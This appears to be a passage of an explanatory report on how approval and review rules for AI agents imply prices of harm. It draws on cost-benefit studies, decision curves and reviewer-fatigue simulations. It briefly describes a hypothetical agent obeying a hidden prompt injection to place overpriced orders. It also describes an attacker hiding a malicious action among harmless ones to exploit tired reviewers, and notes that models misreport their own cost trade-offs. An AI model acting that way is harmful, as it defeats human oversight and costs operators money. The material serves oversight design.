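The retailer's reviewers catch only half of all errors, which doubles the implied ratios. At $3 a review, GPT-5-mini's threshold would suit errors that cost about $13, and GPT-5-nano's would suit errors that cost about $67. GPT-5-nano's threshold is roughly right for a $50 refund, but both are far too low for a $5,000 deletion. Nobody had told the models what an error or a review cost, so these ratios are defaults. An operator who lets the model decide when to escalate uses its default ratio without having chosen it.

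On its own, stating the costs barely changed the small Qwen model's choices, but it helped GPT-5-mini more. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 65% of cases at first, in 76% when the prompt said that an error cost four times as much as a review, and in 87% when the model also did more reasoning.

The fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) that corrected the small Qwen model covered three of the tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards, the model also made the right choice every time on films, which the training had left out. But when no accuracy was stated, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. Its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters most, it scored between 48% and 68%.

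### Asking a model for its price

It would be easier to ask an agent how it weighs errors against reviews. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether the answers are reliable. They gave four models or model versions cases from four medical problems. They asked each model how likely the patient was to have the condition and, separately, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then calculated the costs that best explained each model's choices.

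Those calculated costs correctly predicted 61% to 82% of a model's decisions, compared with only 24% to 60% for the costs that the models themselves reported. An operator should therefore watch what an agent does and give little weight to its own account.

Even the calculated costs were unstable. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the model deferred less often, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although the patients and the consequences were the same. A cost that changes with the prompt is a poor guide to how bad the harm is.

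### Rules that save lives

Economists have been looking for implied prices in public policy for much longer. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on toxic chemicals, and compared their cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved. A later study by Tammy Tengs and John Graham concluded that spending the same money on more cost-effective measures would save another 60,200 lives a year.

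Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that many of the measures never took effect. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the government values life at almost nothing in one place and at billions in another. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were controls on toxic substances that no agency had adopted. Nobody had even proposed the chloroform rule. In the later study, 79 of the 90 environmental measures had never taken effect.

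An agency that adopts a rule costing $10 million per year of life saved values that year at $10 million or more, while an agency that rejects the rule because of its cost values the year at less than that. A consistent agency would adopt cheap measures and reject the most expensive ones.

Heinzerling, a lawyer, was hardly neutral, as she had testified against Graham's appointment to a White House post. But two of her other objections also apply to approval rules. The list sometimes included the same measure twice with very different estimates, such as $2.3 million and $51 million for controlling arsenic at glass plants. It also left out every benefit except longer lives. If a rule prevents asthma as well as deaths, attributing its whole cost to preventing deaths makes saving each life look too expensive. The retailer would make the same mistake if it attributed the full cost of reviewing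 e-mails to preventing leaks, when the reviews also catch wrong prices and rude replies.

### The 65 mph speed limit

Looking at one decision about one risk avoids some of these problems. In 1987, the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour, and 40 did so immediately. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the change raised speeds by about 2.5 miles an hour and death rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

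At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or about $3 million today. States that raised the limit must have valued the time more than the lives, so the figure is a maximum for the value of a statistical life (VSL). The $3 million is less than a quarter of the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation now uses. Valuing travel time at half the wage, as the department once did for local personal trips, would lower the maximum to $770,000 in 1997 dollars.

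The inference assumes that lawmakers knew how many deaths to expect and that they chose as a typical voter would. *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), a companion paper by the same economists, sets out both assumptions. In support, it cites a widely read 1984 report on the 55 mph limit and notes that no state later returned to that limit. This is reasonable evidence that lawmakers could have known the expected number of deaths, but it doesn't show that they believed the forecast. If they expected only a third as many extra deaths, they accepted one death for every 375,000 hours, and the maximum triples to $4.6 million.

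The paper also shows why comparing rules requires caution. Its separate estimates for 21 states ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. These estimates were so uncertain that a statistical test couldn't rule out the same figure for every state, so they aren't good evidence that Wisconsin valued its drivers far more highly. Using only the three clearest results would have made the problem worse by raising the average from $1.14 million to $2.31 million.

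The retailer's two e-mail rules could have the same problem. If the warehouse rate of one leak in 2,000 comes from a single leak among 2,000 e-mails, the true rate could plausibly be as low as one in 79,000. The allow rule would then imply a price of at most $474,000 instead of $12,000, and the two departments might not disagree.

### Habit, haste and liability

An implied price can be wrong even when the retailer has measured the risk accurately, because people approve or refuse things for reasons that have little to do with the harm.

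Habit is one reason that approvals can be a poor guide to the price people put on harm. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. It seems more likely that heavy users both hear about more incidents and get used to clicking "approve" than that people mind a security breach less once they have heard of one, as these approvals would imply if treated as a price.

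Software can also leave people with only bad options. In 80 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had let every action run without a prompt, when the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. At 16.7 cents each, answering 300 prompts costs $50, so turning them all off implies only that together they would have prevented less than $50 of harm. If the software had shown only the five prompts that mattered, the same user might gladly have answered them.

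A participant interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Haste raises the cost of a review but doesn't reduce the harm. If a minute is worth $5 to someone about to miss a deadline, an observer who values that minute at $1 will estimate the harm at a fifth of what the person thinks it is.

Liability can raise or lower the price of harm that an approval policy implies. If the retailer adds names to its shared fraud list without review, although 1% of them are wrong, the policy implies that a wrong entry costs at most $600. That is consistent with the $90 the retailer expects to pay in compensation, but not with the $3,000 that an innocent woman loses, so the policy mostly reflects the retailer's own losses. By contrast, a company might have a lawyer sign every police report so that someone is responsible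 if it is false. If the signature costs $25, one report in 20 is false and the lawyer catches 1% of those, the policy implies that a false report costs at least $50,000. That figure may reflect what the company will pay to have someone to blame, rather than the harm a false report does.

### Separating a wrong price from a wrong probability

Misjudged probabilities are the hardest to detect, because the same decision can come from a low price on harm or a low estimate of the risk. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to accept contracts they might fail to complete. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. If those estimates are too optimistic, an observer who uses the true failure rate will conclude that the model puts a low price on failure.

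The remedy is to record the estimate along with the decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a test in which a model gives a probability, then sees the same evidence afresh with a decision to make and gives the probability again. The test shows whether the model changed its estimate when it had to act or misapplied the costs it was given. The retailer could likewise have managers write down how likely they think a mistake is whenever they approve or refuse a request.

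### Checking the panel's price

The retailer can't use a rule's implied price to justify the same rule, because putting L = c ÷ (d × p) back into the threshold formula returns p, whatever the rule was. The price becomes useful when the retailer compares it with another price for the same harm, such as one implied by a different rule or produced by another method. Refunds make a good first test because the retailer already knows what they cost. If a manager's decisions imply that a $50 refund costs $400, her decisions about leaks probably won't give a reliable price either.

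The panel's $30,000 figure can be checked the same way. Suppose the retailer currently has a lawyer review each police report without an investigation first. With one report in 20 false, that policy is best only if a false report does between $1,000 and $1,800 of harm. The five managers on the panel, who run the policy, put the harm at $10,000.

The managers may have been careless with the policy or in answering the panel's questions. But the policy and the answers could both reflect what they believed if they underestimated how often reports are false. A price of $10,000 is consistent with the present policy if between one in 200 and one in 111 reports is false. In that case, the managers would have reason to change their estimate of how often the agent accuses an innocent customer, but not their price. The retailer can check that estimate by reviewing its old reports.

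## How far the review rate moves when the prices are wrong

After such checks, the retailer may still have several prices for the same harm. The managers and customers on its panel priced a false police report at $10,000 and $50,000, and the highest price for a leaked customer file was 25 times the lowest. A wrong price matters only for actions whose probability of harm lies between the threshold it implies and the correct one, and sometimes no actions fall in that range. If every deletion has a 2% chance of going wrong, all of them go to review at any price above $300, so $5,000 and $50,000 give the same result.

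### Actions near the threshold

Actions of one kind usually differ in risk. Suppose the median action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm, and the base-ten logarithm of that chance follows a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of actions then have a chance of harm between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. (About 0.1% of the curve lies above 100%, and those actions count as certain to do harm.) The review rate, R, is the share of the curve above the threshold:

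R = 1 − Φ(log₁₀ p* + 3)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The 12% threshold for refunds is 2.08 standard deviations above the mean, so about 2% of refunds go to review.

| Harm price L | Review threshold p* | Review rate | Review rate if the price doubles | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (wrong refund) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1.06 |
| $500 | 1.2% | 14% | 22% | 0.69 |
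| $5,000 (deletion) | 0.12% | 47% | 59% | 0.37 |
| $80,000 (leaked file) | 0.0075% | 87% | 92% | 0.11 |

Larger errors move the rate further. Cutting the leak's price tenfold, to $8,000, lowers its review rate from 87% to 55%.

The elasticity in the last column is the percentage by which the review rate rises when the price rises by 1%. A 1% higher price lowers the threshold by about 1%, which brings in the actions just below it. If f(p) is the density of actions at probability p, their share of all actions is 1% of p* × f(p*). Dividing by the share already under review gives

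e = p* × f(p*) ÷ R

For the normal curve above, this becomes

e = φ(z) ÷ (2.303 × R)

where z is log₁₀ p* + 3, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10.

Since p* = c ÷ (d × L), overestimating either the catch rate (d) or the price (L) by 1% lowers p* by about 1%, while overestimating the review cost (c) by 1% raises it by 1%.

A high elasticity can mean little extra work. Doubling the price of a wrong refund doubles the review rate but adds only 19 reviews per 1,000 refunds, while doubling the price of a deletion adds 119 per 1,000. The effect also depends on how spread out the risks are. If their standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, doubling the price of a deletion would raise its review rate from 44% to 67%.

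Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, measured this kind of change on real data. Their program predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day, and an expert can check the prediction. They raised the cost of missing a warm day from 1 review to 500 and kept the cost of a false alarm at 3. The review rate climbed from 1.7% to 44%, then levelled off. The program can miss a warm day only when it predicts a cool one. Since 45% of the test days were cool, the expert was probably checking nearly every cool prediction by the time the rate levelled off.

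### What a wrong threshold costs

Reviewing an action costs c and prevents an average of d × L × p in harm. The net cost of the review is therefore c × (1 − p ÷ p*), which is zero for an action exactly at the threshold. If the retailer uses a wrong threshold, q, the extra cost per action is the sum of these amounts over the actions it treats wrongly:

X = ∫ c × |1 − p ÷ p*| × f(p) dp, taken between q and p*

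The table applies this to deletions, assuming that the true price is $5,000.

| Price the retailer uses | Review rate | Extra cost per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 14% | $2.47 |
| $2,500 | 35% | $0.15 |
| $5,000 | 47% | $0 |
| $10,000 | 59% | $0.10 |
| $50,000 | 82% | $0.62 |

Setting the price at $10,000 instead of $5,000 gives reviewers a quarter more work but has a net cost of only 10 cents per deletion. For every 100 deletions, the 12 extra reviews cost $36 and prevent $26 of harm. The loss is small because the extra reviews go to deletions close to the threshold, where a review nearly pays for itself.

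For small errors, there is a convenient approximation. If the price is wrong by a factor of k, the share of actions treated wrongly is about e × R × ln k. The loss on each runs from nothing at the correct threshold to about c × ln k at the wrong one, so the average is half of that:

X ≈ ½ × c × e × R × (ln k)²

A 10% error in the deletion's price costs about a quarter of a cent per deletion, and a twofold error costs about 12 cents. The approximation fails for tenfold errors, where the cost depends heavily on whether the price was too high or too low.

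Setting the price too low is worse than setting it too high by the same factor. A retailer that reviews every deletion pays only $1.13 more per deletion than it needs to, while one that reviews none loses about $28. The tenfold cut in the leak's price costs $3.18 per e-mail, because the skipped reviews would have cost 96 cents and prevented $4.14 of harm.

Each extra review in the $10,000 example prevents about $2.16 of harm, so the retailer loses about 84 cents per extra review when a review costs $3. When reviewers are fully booked and a review costs $10, it loses about $7.84 per extra review.

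Errors in the estimated probabilities work like errors in the price. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that only one threshold minimises the expected cost and that the cost rises with any constant bias in the estimates. If an agent understates every risk by 0.12 percentage points, the effect is the same as doubling the deletion threshold to 0.24%, which costs 15 cents per deletion. The same error moves the refund threshold only from 12% to 12.12%.

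In the river study, poor estimates of low probabilities may have mattered more than a moderate pricing error would have. A missed warm day was priced at 100 reviews, so the threshold for checking a cool prediction was a 1% chance that the day would be warm. A model trained to predict errors ranked risky days slightly better than the program's own confidence did, but using it cost 36% more. Yu and colleagues had only 1,195 days of data to train it, too few to estimate risks near 1% well.

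### Decision curves

An operator often has to choose between a few fixed rules before anyone has agreed on a price. Vickers and Elkin proposed a method for this kind of choice in medicine in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It compares tests or prediction models over a whole range of thresholds. For each threshold, it calculates a net benefit:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p* ÷ (1 − p*)

For the retailer, TP (true positives) is the number of harmful actions a rule sends to review, FP (false positives) is the number of harmless actions it sends, and n is the total number of actions. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare the last factor to the exchange rate a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer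 has a threshold of 10%, so each unnecessary biopsy offsets one ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

Suppose 1% of the retailer's 10,000 monthly actions are harmful. A narrow rule sends 60% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones to review, and a broad rule sends 90% and 40%. The table shows the net benefit per 10,000 actions, with each row's best policy in bold.

| Harm price | Threshold | Review none | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Review all |
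|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 12% | **0** | −75 | −450 | −1,250 |
| $500 | 1.2% | 0 | **48** | 42 | −20 |
| $1,200 | 0.5% | 0 | 55 | **70** | 50 |
| $5,000 | 0.12% | 0 | 59 | 85 | **88** |

The decision curves plot each column against the threshold. They cross at prices of $105, $600 and about $3,570. If everyone agrees that the harm costs between $700 and $3,000, the retailer can adopt the broad rule without settling on a figure. Vickers and colleagues likewise recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold. In their cancer example, they stop the plot at 20% because they think no patient or doctor should require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

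Figures from different rows aren't comparable. The narrow rule scores 59 at a price of $5,000, where one point is worth about $2,500, and 48 at a price of $500, where one point is worth about $250. For this reason, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, warn against adding or averaging net benefit across thresholds without suitable weights.

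### Cost curves

Computer scientists have a related method, which Drummond and Holte (2006) describe in *Cost Curves*. It puts the cost ratio and the share of harmful actions on one axis. If π is the share of actions that are harmful, the retailer's position on that axis is

x = π(dL − c) ÷ [π(dL − c) + (1 − π)c]

The cost of a rule, as a fraction of the worst possible cost, is then a straight line:

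y = FN × x + FP × (1 − x)

In this formula, FN is the share of harmful actions the rule does not send to review, and FP is the share of harmless actions it does send. For the narrow rule, the line runs from 0.1 to 0.4.

A rule's operating range is the part of the line where the rule beats both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. For the narrow rule, this range corresponds to harm prices from $105 to about $1,340. If a better agent halved the share of harmful actions, the line would stay the same, but the range would correspond to prices from $205 to about $2,690.

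Drawing the line can show that a comparison isn't worth making. Drummond and Holte roughly repeated an earlier experiment comparing ways to train a classifier on sonar data, where one type of error cost up to ten times as much as the other. At ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, always giving the same answer cost less than using any of the trained classifiers.

Millard and colleagues show that, at any given threshold, the same model is best on a decision curve and on a Brier curve, which is a type of cost curve. Decision curves are easier to use when only the price is in dispute, and cost curves are easier when the agent's error rate may change too.

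### When more reviews change the cost or the catch rate

The calculations so far treat c and d as fixed, but both can change with the number of reviews. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, a longer queue raises the cost of time spent on a review, which raises the review threshold. A wrong price then changes the review rate less. If doubling the deletion's price lengthens the queue enough to raise the review cost from $3 to $4, the review rate rises from 47% to 54%, rather than to 59%.

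Reviewer fatigue is a bigger problem, because an operator may not notice that tired reviewers are missing more. Turan, an independent researcher, simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by a programming agent. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Each needless escalation cost 1, running an action that needed approval cost 5, and running one that should have been blocked cost 50. With fixed rules and a language model scoring the risks, escalating almost everything had the lowest cost.

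Turan attributes this result to the ratio of 50 to 1, but it also depends on the mix of actions. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and two-thirds of them were dangerous. On Turan's figures, escalating all 125 actions costs 73 points and running them all costs 1,810. If only 1% of the actions were dangerous, in the same proportions, running everything would cost 0.22 points per action and escalating everything would cost 0.99. Escalating everything costs less only if more than about 4.5% of actions are dangerous.

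The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the gate escalated everything, but 42% got through when it escalated 64% of actions. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%.

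An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack had no chance with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and didn't measure it in people, so the numbers are only illustrative. But if the retailer's reviewers tire as Anthropic's testers did, the calculations above underestimate the extra cost of pricing deletions too high.

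### Errors that spread

One unreviewed mistake can also lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival. The agent then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before anyone checks.

They model the expected cost per action as

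T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

The share of actions that run without review is a, the expected harm from one of them is h, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the best policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If β is positive and h is less than c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

a* = (c − h) ÷ (2 × β × h)

with a maximum of 1.

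With β = 1.5, Darapaneni and colleagues report an optimum of 0.78 when h is a third of c, and 0.08 when h is 0.8 of c. Their formula gives the second figure, but it gives 0.67 instead of 0.78 for the first. It would give 0.78 if h were 0.30 of c, so they may have rounded the ratio in the text.

An operator who followed the printed figure would review 22% of actions instead of 33%, but its costs would be less than 1% above the minimum.

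A wrong value of β could matter more. When h is a third of c, the best policy is to review nothing if β is 1, but two-thirds of actions if β is 3. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured β or h in a working system. They also treat all actions as equally risky and assume that a review prevents all the harm, so their model can't replace a threshold for individual actions.

### Finding the price that changes the decision

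In the FAIR example, the retailer's agent sends 6,000 e-mails with customer records each year. Reviewing them all loses $10,000 a year if a leak is priced at $80,000 and the filter misses 10% of wrong addresses.

The retailer should start by setting a plausible range for each input and varying one input at a time. The ranges below come from the earlier estimates and experiments.

| Input | Range | Yearly gain from review at the low end | Yearly gain at the high end |
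|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a leak | $20,000 to $500,000 | −$16,000 | $32,000 |
| Share of wrong addresses the filter misses | 3% to 30% | −$15,600 | $6,000 |
| Catch rate | 0.136 to 0.76 | −$15,800 | −$5,800 |
| Cost of a review | $2.49 to $4.73 | −$6,900 | −$20,400 |

Only the price of a leak and the filter's miss rate can each change the decision alone. Review becomes worth its cost when a leak costs more than $180,000 or when the filter's miss rate exceeds 22.5%.

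Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. For example, at a price of $500,000, a catch rate of 0.136 would make review a waste of money again. A computer can test such combinations by drawing all four inputs at random thousands of times. For the two inputs that matter most, trying three values of each is enough, and this can be done by hand.

| Price of a leak | Filter misses 3% | Filter misses 10% | Filter misses 30% |
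|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −$17,400 | −$16,000 | −$12,000 |
| $80,000 | −$15,600 | −$10,000 | $6,000 |
| $500,000 | −$3,000 | $32,000 | $132,000 |

Suppose the middle value of each input has a 50% chance of being right, the other two have 25% each, and the two inputs are independent. Reviewing the e-mails then gains the retailer an average of $4,525 a year, even though it loses $10,000 if both middle values are right. The possible gains are so much larger than the possible losses that the retailer should review the e-mails unless it learns more.

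The retailer can calculate the expected value of perfect information to decide whether learning more is worthwhile. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2023) defines it as the average result of choosing the best policy after learning the truth, minus the result of the policy that is best on average now. If the retailer knew both inputs, it would review only in the three cases with a gain and would average $13,000 a year. Knowing both is therefore worth $13,000 − $4,525 = $8,475 a year. Knowing only the miss rate is worth $3,725, and knowing only the price is worth about $7,500.

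These are upper limits, because no real study gives perfect information. Cruz and Korthauer's example is a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer, tested on 2,403 patients. The limit there was equivalent to finding at most three more cancers per 1,000 decisions.

### Facts and values

The $7,500 figure is misleading because no study could show the retailer which price is right. The low price counts only the retailer's own losses, while the high one also includes what customers would demand for giving up their privacy. Giving each a 25% chance treats a disagreement about which losses should count as if it were uncertainty about a fact.

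Some of the price depends on facts the retailer can find out, such as how many hours its lawyer needs and how many customers leave after a leak. But more data won't settle whose losses count, or whether to use willingness to pay or willingness to accept.

In medicine, *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio behind a treatment threshold as typically subjective, varying between doctors and between patients. Cruz and Korthauer therefore use probabilities to represent uncertainty about a test's performance, and a range of thresholds to represent differences in preference. Their cancer model was almost certain to be the best option at a threshold of 6%, but had only a 74% chance at 41%. Data on more patients could settle which option is better at 41%, but couldn't determine which of the two thresholds a patient should prefer.

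Turan's study found a similar disagreement. Three language-model reviewers labelled the same 125 actions, one instructed to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Collecting more labels would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't close it.

The retailer should therefore calculate the value of information separately for each price. A security analyst could spend a day sending test e-mails through the filter, which would cost about $1,000.

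| Price of a leak | Best policy now | Value of knowing the filter's miss rate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | No review | $0 |
| $80,000 | No review | $1,500 |
| $500,000 | Review | $750 |

None of these values is close to the $3,725 from the combined calculation. Someone who accepts the low price has no reason to test the filter, since review wouldn't be worth its cost even if the filter missed 30% of wrong addresses. At the middle price, the test could pay for itself within a year.

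A better filter might also make the disagreement irrelevant. If it missed only 3% of wrong addresses, review would lose money at all three prices. Even at the lowest price, the filter would prevent $2,800 of losses a year, so everyone should agree to buy it if it costs less than that.
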